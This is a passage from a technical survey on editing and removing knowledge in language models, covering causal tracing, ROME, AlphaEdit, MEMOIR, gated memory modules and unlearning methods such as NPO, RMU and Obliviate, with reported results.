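ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing finds the right place, editing a fact should work best in the layer where tracing gives the strongest result for it.

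Causal tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6 of GPT-J, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME worked almost equally well in every layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that editing methods normally change.

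Meng and colleagues had reported a match between tracing and editing, but they compared averages over many facts. Middle layers can be the best place to edit on average even if tracing doesn't help to choose the layer for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the task, including one that erased a fact without replacing it. Tracing results were related to editing success in only one variant, which imitated the tracing procedure itself, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better.

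Editing the weights of one layer can override a fact even if that layer does not appear to store it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the old fact was stored, and so about whether the edit removed it.

### Why repeated edits damage a model

Developers must edit a model repeatedly to keep it up to date, and each edit slightly disturbs other keys. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes the usual result, which is gradual and then catastrophic forgetting. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited a model built for step-by-step reasoning and then tested it on mathematics problems. Its average accuracy had fallen by 2.74 points after ten ROME edits and was almost zero after 100.

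They suggest that the cause lies in how unevenly a model's internal vectors vary. The vectors differ a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For a direction numbered k, they measure the relative effect of an edit as

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| ÷ σₖ,

where cₖ is the change that the edit makes in that direction and σₖ reflects how much n sample vectors normally vary in it. When σₖ is tiny, even a small edit can swamp the normal signal. Larger values of Rₖ went with less reliable edits for ROME and MEMIT, which fits the theory but doesn't prove it, and Ren and colleagues themselves call it a hypothesis.

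*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), instead locates the weakness in the strongest directions of the weight matrices. Their method, REVIVE, protects those directions, and they tested it with up to 20,000 edits. This explanation and the earlier one could both be right, since this one concerns the model's weights and the earlier one concerns the vectors that pass through the model.

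### Editing only where nothing else is stored

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced, restricts each edit to directions that other knowledge does not use. They take the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as a sample of what the model should keep, and call this matrix K₀. They then calculate a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. Multiplying any proposed change Δ by P gives

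(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the sampled facts keep their old values however large the edit is.

In the two-by-two example, an editor who needs to protect only (0, 1) can still change (1, 0) freely. If (1, 1) also needs protection, the protected keys cover the whole plane, P is zero and no edit is possible. Real models have a similar problem because almost no direction is completely empty. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as empty if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the sampled keys use it, is below 0.01, which makes the protection approximate.

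Llama 3 8B was given 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the intended answer.

| Method | Edited prompts | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| ROME | 64.40 | 61.42 | 49.44 |
| MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |

AlphaEdit clearly did best, and the model's general abilities held up through 3,000 edits. But the score for similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points, so the guarantee for the sampled facts did not cover all the neighbours of the edited facts. AlphaEdit's advantage also depends on the model, since MEMIT scored 98.55 per cent on edited prompts on GPT-J after the same number of edits.

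Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated these experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and got nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits. They then continued to 10,000 edits. By 5,000, all four models they tested had fallen to about 50 per cent on edited prompts. By 10,000, GPT-J had recovered to 97.8 per cent and Llama 3 8B to 69.4 per cent, while the other two had not recovered. Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether GPT-J's recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a reading test, dropped from above 0.8 to below 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

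AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, perhaps because their layers are built differently. Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when their probability scores were excellent. They could not determine whether the editing or the published code caused the incoherence.

### Putting the edits in a separate memory

Another solution is to leave the original matrix unchanged. MEMOIR, from *Lifelong Model Editing with Minimal Overwrite and Informed Retention for LLMs* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), adds a second matrix of the same size to one middle layer. This residual memory starts at zero, and all edits go into it.

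MEMOIR limits each edit to a small part of its memory. It finds the N largest activations (the numbers in the key) for the edited prompt, shuffles their positions in a fixed way, and changes only the weights attached to the resulting positions. Different facts therefore tend to use different weights, which reduces overwriting. For a new prompt, MEMOIR computes the positions in the same way and finds the past edit that shares the most of them. If the shared fraction reaches a threshold, the layer adds the memory's output to its normal output. Otherwise the model runs as if nobody had edited it. This switch makes MEMOIR similar to the gated stores in the next section, but simpler.

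After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMOIR scored 0.94 on edited questions, 0.85 on reworded ones and 1.00 on unrelated ones. AlphaEdit scored 0.84, 0.77 and 0.56, and MEMIT scored zero on all three. MEMOIR's perfect score on unrelated questions is consistent with those questions not triggering its memory. The tests don't cover facts that follow from an edited one.

### Consequences and free answers

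If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and a visitor from Seattle would need a flight to see it. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. A ROME or MEMIT edit stores one association, such as the Space Needle's location, and has no mechanism for updating these consequences. Even the reversed statement of the same fact needs a separate edit.

Ren and colleagues tested whether models could apply the consequences of an edit, using a score called portability that covers reversed facts, other names for the same thing, and further reasoning. They also had each model write its own answers, and another model judged whether the meaning was right. Many earlier tests were easier because they only compared the probabilities of given answers. In Fang and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 94.5 per cent on edited questions from the ZsRE dataset. When Ren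 and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with free answers, it scored 69.5 per cent on edited questions and 8.6 per cent on portability. They used a newer model and a different number of edits, so the change in testing may not explain the whole drop.

The reasoning model they edited, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, did worse. The table gives its percentage scores on ZsRE. SCR uses retrieval instead of editing.

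| Method | Edited fact, one edit | Consequences, one edit | Edited fact, many edits | Consequences, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3.00 | 4.36 | 3.00 | 4.36 |
| ROME | 36.00 | 17.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.00 | 8.88 | 46.00 | 7.62 |
| SCR | 85.00 | 41.87 | 90.00 | 45.26 |

In some cases the edited model began with the correct next word, but its reasoning then led back to the outdated fact. Retrieval scored far higher on every measure in the table, although it makes each answer slower. Retrieval still scored below half on consequences, so part of the difficulty comes from the questions themselves.

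### Has the old fact gone?

If an edited model can still reach Seattle by reasoning, it must still hold the old association somewhere. In the two-by-two example, the edited matrix no longer returns (1, 0) for any key, because its first row is zero. But a real model has dozens of layers, and ROME changes only one. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that this layer need not be where the fact was stored.

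MEMOIR removes even less, because the original matrix still holds every old fact, and a question that doesn't reach the threshold will get the old answer. SCR gave the best answers in Ren and colleagues' tests without changing the model's weights, so correct new answers are not evidence that the old fact has been removed.

An edit may also draw attention to what a developer wanted to hide. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, shows that someone with the weights can identify the edited layer from the rank-one pattern of a ROME edit, and the relation from the edited matrix. Anyone who also has the added matrix can subtract it to undo the edit, as with an adapter.

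Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested whether the old fact still influences the model. For the Space Needle, a tester would have to ask which landmarks Seattle has, ask questions that depend on the location without naming it, and let the model reason at length before answering. These tests would still cover only one association. A memorised paragraph about the Space Needle is a sequence of words rather than a single subject and object, so editing it out requires different methods.

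## Can new knowledge be stored in separate gated modules?

MEMOIR stores its edits outside the original weights and switches them on only for questions that resemble an edited one. Gated modules extend this idea from single facts to whole paragraphs and document collections. A developer freezes the original model, trains new weights beside it, and adds a gate that computes how strongly the new weights should affect each answer. This design should preserve the model's existing knowledge and let the developer remove the new content later by deleting the module.

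Training a model's original weights on new text can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge. In *Deep Fusion Memory*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and its average score on six sets of factual questions fell from 22.7 to 15.1. Training an ordinary adapter instead gave 14.7, so freezing the original weights is not enough to prevent this drop if the adapter affects every answer. Part of the drop may come from a change in how the model phrases its answers, since such tests compare short answers with a reference.

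### One adapter per memory

*Memorization and Knowledge Injection in Gated LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) introduced MEGa (Memory Embedded in Gated LLMs), which gives every new paragraph its own adapter. MEGa first runs the paragraph through the frozen model and averages the internal vectors near the last layer. This average is an embedding that represents roughly what the paragraph is about, and MEGa stores it as the paragraph's key, Kᵢ. It then trains an adapter, AᵢBᵢ, to make the model produce the paragraph when asked, "Tell me a story that you memorized." Requests to recall something worked much better than requests to make something up.

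When a user asks a question q, MEGa computes its embedding f(q) in the same way and multiplies it by each key to get a match score. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

gᵢ = exp(β f(q)·Kᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(β f(q)·Kⱼ).

The model then answers with the matrices

W′ = W + Σ gᵢAᵢBᵢ.

Suppose there are two memories, with match scores of 4 and 2, and β is 1. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e² is about 7.4, the first adapter gets a weight of 54.6 ÷ 62.0, or 0.88, and the second gets 0.12. Lowering β to 0.1 would give weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which blends the two memories almost equally. MEGa calculates the weights once per question and uses them in every layer.

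This gate's adapter weights always add up to one, so it cannot switch every adapter off, even when a question is unrelated to all the stored paragraphs.

Pan and colleagues tested MEGa on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two kinds of paragraph, each about 42 words long. Some described events in an invented character's life, and others came from Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, after the model's training data ended. The model learned 50 paragraphs one at a time, and the researchers repeated this with 20 sets of each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about the paragraphs, followed by scores on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

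| Method | Characters | Events | MMLU after characters | MMLU after events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 8.2 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, one paragraph at a time | 12.6 | 17.9 | 55.7 | 56.3 |
| Adapter merged into the model after each paragraph | 0.8 | 0.5 | 47.9 | 46.9 |
| Full fine-tuning on all 50 together | 54.8 | 76.9 | 60.6 | 60.9 |
| MEGa | 72.5 | 78.0 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
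| MEGa, recalling the paragraph first | 80.7 | 84.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 |
| Retrieval | 82.6 | 88.8 | 62.6 | 62.6 |

Models that learned one paragraph at a time without a gate often recalled the latest paragraph whatever they were asked. A penalty on large weight changes raised the scores for full fine-tuning to only 25.5 per cent on characters and 31.3 per cent on events. MEGa avoided most of this forgetting and lost less than a point on the four MMLU subjects tested, but these subjects (algebra, anatomy, astronomy and business ethics) are a narrow sample of general knowledge.

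MEGa's remaining errors came largely from the gate. The correct adapter had the highest weight for 85.0 per cent of questions about characters and 87.8 per cent of those about events. When Pan and colleagues tested each adapter alone, accuracy on characters was 89.6 per cent, 17 points higher than with all 50 adapters. On events the difference was only 3 points. All 50 stories in a set concern the same character, so their keys are harder to tell apart. A stronger embedding model from OpenAI reduced the problem.

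In the recall-first version, the model writes out the relevant paragraph and then answers with that text in its prompt. This version did nearly as well as retrieval, which used the same embeddings to find a paragraph. Most of retrieval's advantage over plain MEGa therefore seems to come from having the words in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues also found that models use facts more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt.

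Some questions required two memories, for example whether a character had won a talent show in the same state where he later performed a poem. With β at 0.1, MEGa answered 49.6 per cent correctly for characters and 70.4 per cent for events. Full fine-tuning on all the paragraphs together scored slightly higher, at 54.4 and 75.2 per cent, while learning them in sequence gave 9.6 and 20.0 per cent. Adding two adapters together can therefore combine the knowledge they store, at least for short factual comparisons.

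This test used only 50 paragraphs, which total about 2,100 words, or 12 kilobytes of text. Each paragraph's adapter has rank 128 and covers two matrices in each of Llama's 32 MLP layers, which comes to about 151 million trainable parameters. Together, the 50 adapters have nearly as many parameters as Llama itself. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that storage grows with every new memory and suggest sharing or pruning the adapter weights. Until someone does this successfully, MEGa is more useful as evidence that gating prevents interference than as a way to store documents.

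A gate also does not ensure that a frozen model will use an added memory. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) compared six ways of attaching a memory to GPT-2 and tested them on long conversations. With a small memory, the gated version and two others retained almost nothing, scoring below 0.4 per cent, while the other three scored 7 to 18 per cent. All six reached similar scores when the memory was ten times larger.

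### Tables that the text itself addresses

A second design replaces the separate adapters with one very large table, and the model reads only a few rows for each input. In a memory layer, the model compares a vector computed from the input with many learned keys and reads the values paired with the best-matching keys. Sparse memory fine-tuning adds facts to such a layer by training only the rows that the model reads often for the new text but rarely for other text. Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a fixed rule to compute row addresses from the last few tokens, so the same phrase always leads to the same rows.

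A phrase can mean different things in different sentences, so the model also needs a gate to decide how much of a row to use. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, built a module of this kind. It joins the rows it has read into one vector, e, and calculates

k = W_K e + b_K and v = W_V e + b_V,

g = σ(k·h ÷ √d),

h′ = h + gv.

Here h is the model's running vector at that position, d is its length, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which always lies between 0 and 1. If the rows fit the context and k·h ÷ √d is 2, the gate is 0.88 and most of v gets through. At −2 the gate is 0.12, and at −5 it is below 0.01, so it can almost close, unlike MEGa's gate.

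Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MeKi*, use an even simpler address, with one row in every layer for each token in the vocabulary. Their gate is added to the row, not multiplied by it:

y = RMSNorm(W_out(e + σ(W_gate h))),

where RMSNorm rescales the result to a standard size. The context can therefore shift what the row contributes but cannot switch it off. MeKi aims to make small models more capable on phones, which have plenty of storage but little computing power. After training from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a model with 1.7 billion ordinary parameters and a table of 1.1 billion averaged 59.7 on ten tests, compared with 56.0 without the table and 60.5 for an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters. It ran at practically the same speed as the model without the table.

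MeKi's table is little help for removal. The model learns its rows together with everything else during pretraining, and the row for a token such as "Paris" would be used in every sentence containing that token, whether about the city, the treaty or a person with that name.

### Writing new facts into a table

Gao and colleagues tested whether facts can be added to a table after training, and what the model can then do with them. They attached two new memory modules to a frozen GPT-2 and trained them on 50 invented sentences, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". In half the runs, they changed only the rows looked up for these sentences. In the other half, they also changed W_K and W_V, the projections that every row passes through. They ran both versions with and without a penalty for altering the module's output on ordinary text, and repeated each of the four combinations three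 times.

The table gives average percentages. "Right answer" is how often the correct words appeared anywhere in the reply to a question about a stored fact. "Wrong subject" is how often the model answered a question about an unfamiliar subject with an answer it had stored for another subject. The last column shows the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text.

| Weights changed | Penalty | Trained sentences completed | Right answer | Wrong subject | Rise in perplexity |
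|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows only | No | 100 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 0.09 |
| Rows only | Yes | 100 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 0.05 |
| Rows and projections | No | 100 | 28.7 | 31.3 | 0.34 |
| Rows and projections | Yes | 100 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 0.21 |

Every version completed all the trained sentences, but none answered questions well. Changing the projections led to more correct answers, but when Gao and colleagues asked about subjects the model had never seen, it gave the stored answers about as often. The model may mostly have learned to answer any question about a founding date with one of its stored years. Subtracting one percentage from the other would not give the true rate of correct recall, because the two count different events.

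The addressing rule probably explains much of this. The last two or three tokens determine which rows the module reads, so it reads the same rows at the final word of every prompt that ends "was founded in the year", whatever the subject's name. The name can affect the answer only through rows read earlier and through h. When Gao and colleagues gave the model such prompts about unfamiliar subjects, it gave an answer stored for another subject in 68 to 81 per cent of cases. Questions end in different words, and at their last position the module read none of the rows that training had changed. Allen-Zhu and Li found a less literal form of this problem with fixed biographies.

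Two recent commercial-scale models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, contain tables of this general type. Gao and colleagues wrote 132 answers to the Qwen table, restoring it after each one. In all 132 cases, the first token of the intended answer was the most probable next token after the edit, though in 39 it had been before the edit too. Six attempts on the DeepSeek model used a cruder optimisation method. One succeeded, and another caused an answer that had ranked first to lose that position. These results show that someone can write to a table in a large model, but they cover only the first token of each answer. They also don't show how many facts the table could hold at once, because it was restored each time.

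### Facts that go out of date

A user who preferred Boston in March may prefer Seattle in June, and a useful memory should give the right city for either date. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tried to build this ability into adapters for a frozen model with 3 billion parameters. Despite the name, their method does not use DeepSeek's tables. They trained each adapter on dated facts and gave the model the current time as a set of numbers that scale and shift its internal vectors. The prompt contained only the question.

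The adapters could store facts. In an early experiment, one adapter recalled 92 of 100 facts without any reminder in the prompt. The adapters also seemed to learn about time. In another experiment, after 100 facts had changed, the models gave the new value a higher probability than the old one 94.8 per cent of the time. But that test used dates from training and compared only those two probabilities.

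In the main test, the models had to write their own answers seven days after the relevant fact was recorded. Siavoshian and colleagues had excluded all fact ages between five and nine days from training. They counted a case as correct only if the model gave the old value before the change and the new value after it. The adapters succeeded in 0 of 62 cases, compared with 62 for retrieving four dated records and 59 for putting the whole dated history in the prompt. Both of these methods discarded records from after the date in question, which made the choice much easier.

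An assistant judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and no independent human checked the judgements. Word matching would have credited the adapters with 11 cases, because it accepts an answer that names the right city even if it also names a conflicting one. By either method, the adapters did far worse than retrieval. Freezing or shuffling the clock left their reviewed score at zero, so the test cannot show whether they used the time.

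Siavoshian and colleagues also gave each version of a fact its own module, with one gate to select the subject and another to select the version. The gates selected the right subject 73 per cent of the time, the right version 42 per cent, and both 22 per cent. Shuffling the clock gave slightly better results, so the second gate had not learned to use the clock. A developer who needs only current answers could avoid the problem by deleting the old module whenever a fact changes, but then the system could no longer answer questions about the past.

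### Modules for whole collections

Several systems from 2026 store far more than 50 paragraphs by putting a whole collection of documents into one module. They differ mainly in how that module connects to the original model: at its output, inside its layers, or only through written messages.

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, join them at the output. Two added networks, trained on Wikipedia, each predict the next token alongside the frozen model, and a small router decides how much weight to give each prediction. New facts go into a separate list of questions and answers:

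p = (1 − α) p_core + α p_list,

where p_core is the mixture of the three predictions and p_list gives all its probability to the stored answer. A classifier estimates whether the closest entry in the list really answers the question. If so, α is 0.8 and the system copies the stored answer, and if not, α is zero.

Lu and colleagues added to a list 200 facts that each of two models had got wrong. When they asked the same questions again, Llama 3.1 8B answered all of them correctly and Mistral 7B answered 99.5 per cent correctly. Among 400 other questions that the models had previously answered correctly, only one answer changed, from the correct year of a film's release to a full date. The test reused the stored wording, so it provides little evidence about rephrased questions. The list was kept outside the router, and letting the router control it cut its benefit on three sets of questions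 from about 8 or 9 points to about 1, because the router had learned to ignore the list while it was still mostly empty.

Deep Fusion Memory works inside the model's layers. A search program finds the Wikipedia passages most closely related to each 32-token chunk of training text. An added network then learns to predict the embeddings of those passages from the preceding text, so no search is needed later. Four layers of the frozen model attend to the predicted embeddings, and a gate between 0 and 1 scales the result for each attention head.

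This raised Mistral 7B's average on six sets of questions from 13.6 to 27.2, and Qwen3-8B's from 22.7 to 26.5. Retrieval scored 23.4 with Mistral and 20.9 with Qwen, but it supplied only one passage per question, so it was not a demanding comparison. The module lowered Qwen's score on one set, WebQA, from 41.8 to 39.5 even though Wei and colleagues had not changed the original weights, so freezing a model does not by itself preserve its behaviour.

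MeMo keeps the memory and the main model furthest apart. *MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model, the memory model, on questions and answers that another model has written about a collection of texts. The main model is left unchanged. It breaks a user's question into simpler ones, asks the memory model these in ordinary text, and reasons from the replies. This works even with a commercial model whose weights are secret. On questions about ten long books and film scripts, MeMo scored 53.6 per cent with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the main model, about twice the best retrieval method's 26.6 per cent. With Qwen2.5-32B, MeMo scored 26.9 per cent and the best retrieval method 21.4 per cent. On another test, BrowseComp-Plus, retrieval scored slightly higher than MeMo with the Qwen model, at 56.1 per cent against 54.2 per cent.

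Adding a second collection is harder. Quek and colleagues trained two memory models on separate halves of the books and scripts, then merged their weights into one. They tried six merging methods in 14 configurations. The best scored 11 points lower with Qwen, and 19 points lower with Gemini, than a single model trained on both halves. MEGa's adapters avoid some of this interference because the gate selects among them for each question.

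### What deleting a module removes

The amount of unrelated material that a developer would lose along with an unwanted text depends on how the system divides its contents.

| System | Where new content goes | Smallest part a developer can delete |
|---|---|---|
| MEGa | One adapter per paragraph | One paragraph |
| Addressed table | Rows that similar phrases share | A row, which other facts may need |
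| Mixture-of-Memories | Two networks and a list of facts | One listed fact, or a whole network |
| Deep Fusion Memory | One network per collection | The whole collection |
| MeMo | One model per collection | The whole collection |

MEGa separates added texts most cleanly. Each adapter starts from the original model and learns only its own paragraph, and the gate has no trained weights. Deleting an adapter and its key therefore leaves exactly the same system as retraining without the added paragraph, and takes almost no work. The key has to be deleted too because MEGa computed it from the text.

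Siavoshian and colleagues tested this kind of deletion on TOFU's invented authors, using a bank of separate modules with a similar gate. Adding the modules raised recall from 0.01 to 0.98 for the authors they planned to forget and from 0.00 to 0.97 for the others. After they deleted the first group's modules, recall returned to 0.01 for those authors and stayed at 0.97 for the rest. The researchers caution that this does not rule out recovery of related information. In their system with separate modules for each version of a fact, deletion affected the remaining knowledge more, changing accuracy on the other versions by up to 4.4 points.

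The softmax gate may be one reason why deletion can affect other answers. In the earlier example with match scores of 4 and 2, deleting the first adapter raises the second one's weight from 0.12 to 1. A question about the deleted memory then activates an unrelated adapter at full strength, and the model may give a confident wrong answer. A gate that can reject every module, like the classifier in Mixture-of-Memories, would avoid this.

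Rows in a shared table are harder to delete. For the prompt "The chemical symbol for gold is", Gao and colleagues identified 96 candidate rows in the Qwen table and changed 80, leaving alone the 16 that four control prompts also used. A developer who had written thousands of facts would find many more overlaps, and restoring the old rows for one fact could damage others written later. If training had also changed the shared projections, no set of rows would contain the whole effect of a fact.

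Removing every added module is simpler and restores the original model, as it does with any adapter on frozen weights. *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) attached a removable memory of this kind to Qwen3-4B through 11 small networks. The memory was unreliable, retrieving the right fact in 94.4 per cent of 54 clean cases but only 57.6 per cent of all 132 cases.

Restoring the original model also restores everything it had learned before. One of Pan and colleagues' Wikipedia paragraphs is about Oliver Coppard's re-election as mayor of South Yorkshire in May 2024. Coppard had been mayor since 2022, which Llama's training data covers, so the model might still name him as mayor after a developer deletes the adapter. If a module replaced an outdated fact, deleting the module would bring the outdated answer back. A module added after pretraining can also override memorised novels and private addresses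 from the web, but deleting the module cannot remove them. For deletion to remove that text, developers would have had to put it in a separate module during pretraining, which a later section covers.

Content that starts out in its own module may not stay there. To save space, Pan and colleagues propose having the model repeatedly recall its stored memories, training the original weights on them, and then phasing out some of the adapters. After that training, deleting a memory's adapter would leave a copy in the original weights.

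## How does unlearning by further training work?

Text that a model learned during pretraining has no module of its own for a developer to delete. The usual alternative is to train the model further so that it gets worse at the unwanted text. On its own this can ruin the model's other abilities, so most methods minimise a loss with up to three parts. In the general form that Xu and colleagues give,

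total loss = λ_f × forget loss + λ_r × retain loss + γ × distance from the original weights.

The numbers λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each part counts. The forget loss falls as the model moves away from the unwanted content, and methods differ mainly in how they define this loss. The retain loss is usually the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set. Some developers instead penalise any change in the model's predictions on those examples, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The third part is optional.

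Training on the whole retain set would take too long for a large model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore used one retained example for each example to be forgotten, so the amount of computation depended on how many examples were to be forgotten, not on the size of the training data.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss is the negative of the ordinary training loss. Minimising it lowers the probability the model assigns to the forget set. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it reverses the gradient descent used in normal training.

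Normal training slows down by itself because the loss cannot fall below zero. Reversed training, which raises the loss, has no such limit. A passage with a probability of one in a million has an ordinary loss of 13.8, one with a probability of one in a trillion has a loss of 27.6, and further training can raise it further still. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that in a simple classifier the push on the weights stays about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted label. For a two-class model, they prove that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

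In experiments on language models, performance on other questions soon dropped to zero and the answers turned into gibberish. The model briefly became more like the retrained reference, then less like it. In the smallest task, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth training step, but the best step at which to stop varied from task to task and followed no clear pattern.

Stopping once the average accuracy is low enough can also leave some passages memorised. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) used gradient ascent on 32 passages of 200 tokens that GPT-Neo models were known to reproduce. They stopped when the model correctly predicted an average of no more than 33 per cent of the tokens, which is the accuracy of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on text it was not trained on. The model still predicted more than 60 per cent of the tokens in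 five passages, and less than 10 per cent in eight others. To fix this, they proposed selective gradient ascent, which involves testing every passage after each round and training only on those the model still predicts too accurately.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), weakens the push as a passage becomes less likely. It adapts a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and leaves out the preferred ones. Let r be the passage's current probability divided by its original probability. The forget loss is then

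(2 ÷ β) × average of log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Differentiating this gives the same direction as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and the two methods make the same change. Suppose β is 0.1 and the passage has become ten billion times less likely. Then r^β = (10⁻¹⁰)^0.1 = 0.1, and W = 0.2 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.18.

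| How much less likely the passage has become | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 times | 1 | 0.48 |
| 10 billion times | 1 | 0.18 |
| 100 billion billion times | 1 | 0.02 |

Cutting the probability of a 100-token passage by a factor of ten billion, spread evenly, lowers each token's probability by only about a fifth, for example from 0.99 to 0.79. Greedy decoding would still recite the whole passage. NPO therefore needs a small β to keep lowering the probability beyond this point, because with β at 1 the weight W would already be practically zero. If β is close to zero, however, W stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

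In the same two-class model, NPO also moves the weights away from their original values, but far more slowly. The distance grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the training length adds roughly the same distance.

Adding a retain loss improved the removal as well as the model's other answers, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact, so the model gives a fluent answer with the wrong details. A model that had never read about an author would often do the same, so this behaviour matches the retrained reference well. But a real person might prefer that the model give no answer about them rather than an invented one.

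### Refusals and substitute answers

A developer can avoid invented answers by choosing the replacement response. Maini and colleagues paired the questions in the forget set with 100 versions of "I don't know" and trained on these pairs alongside the retain set. The loss has a natural end point because the model only has to learn a new answer. However, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, models trained this way also gave "I don't know" responses to common-sense questions.

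*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) compares how readable a model's answers remain after different kinds of training. On a test about hazardous biology, the original model had a readability score of 5.53. The score fell to zero after gradient ascent, 1.71 after NPO and 3.11 after training towards refusals, so even the least damaging of the three reduced readability by almost half.

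A refusal is also weak evidence that anything was removed from the weights, and a model that refuses only for certain names reveals whose data someone asked to remove. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) tries to combine refusal with erasure, partly for this reason.

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget Harry Potter by training it on substitute text instead of refusals. As Lizzo and Heck describe the method, it first trains a second model further on the books. It then compares the two models' predictions to find the words that depend most on the books, replaces those words with generic expressions, and trains the original model to predict the generic versions. Maini and colleagues report that later work found some information about Harry Potter remained.

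### Scrambling internal representations

The methods so far all change the probabilities of particular words, so they need examples of what the model should stop producing. For a broad subject such as making biological weapons, nobody can list every dangerous answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead disrupts the internal vectors that the model computes when it reads about the subject. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives its loss as

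average of ‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α × average of ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here h(x_f) is the vector at a chosen layer when the model reads a text from the forget set, and u is a random direction fixed throughout training. The number c sets how far along that direction the vector should go. In the second term, h(x_r) and h₀(x_r) are the new and original vectors for a retained text, and α sets how strongly the loss penalises the difference between them. After training, the later layers receive almost the same meaningless vector whenever the input concerns the forbidden subject, so they get little usable information from it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a later variant that adjusts c to the size of the model's own vectors.

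RMU grew out of CUT, a method that Li, Pan and colleagues designed to give a model a novice's knowledge of dangerous subjects (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). CUT calculated its direction by subtracting the vector for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from the vector for "You are a novice at bioterrorism". RMU replaced this direction with a random one. Both methods change only a few layers, so they need little enough compute to be practical for fairly large models.

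### Changing one word in six

Stopping exact recitation may be enough for a copyright complaint, and *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) aims to do only that. The method selects one token after every five in a memorised passage. At each selected position, it takes the model's ten most probable tokens, deletes the top one and rescales the other nine to add up to 1. If the correct word had a probability of 0.90 and the main alternatives had 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the new targets would be 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The forget loss is the KL divergence from these targets. At all other positions, a second loss keeps the model's predictions as they were.

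Training has a clear stopping point, unlike gradient ascent, because the targets are definite probabilities. The alternatives come from the model's own predictions, so the replacement usually fits the sentence. The method skips any token with a probability of 100 per cent, because there would be no sensible alternatives to promote.

Russinovich and Salem tested four models with six to eight billion parameters. They first trained each model to recite ten artificial articles of about 380 words, then applied Obliviate. The longest match between the model's output and the original fell from more than 360 words to 4 or 5. For excerpts from ten well-known books that were in the models' pretraining data, it fell to between 2 and 5 words. Russinovich and Salem call this measure the longest common subsequence, which normally allows gaps between the matching words. Two unrelated English articles would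 share more than five words by that definition, so the figures are probably lengths of unbroken runs.

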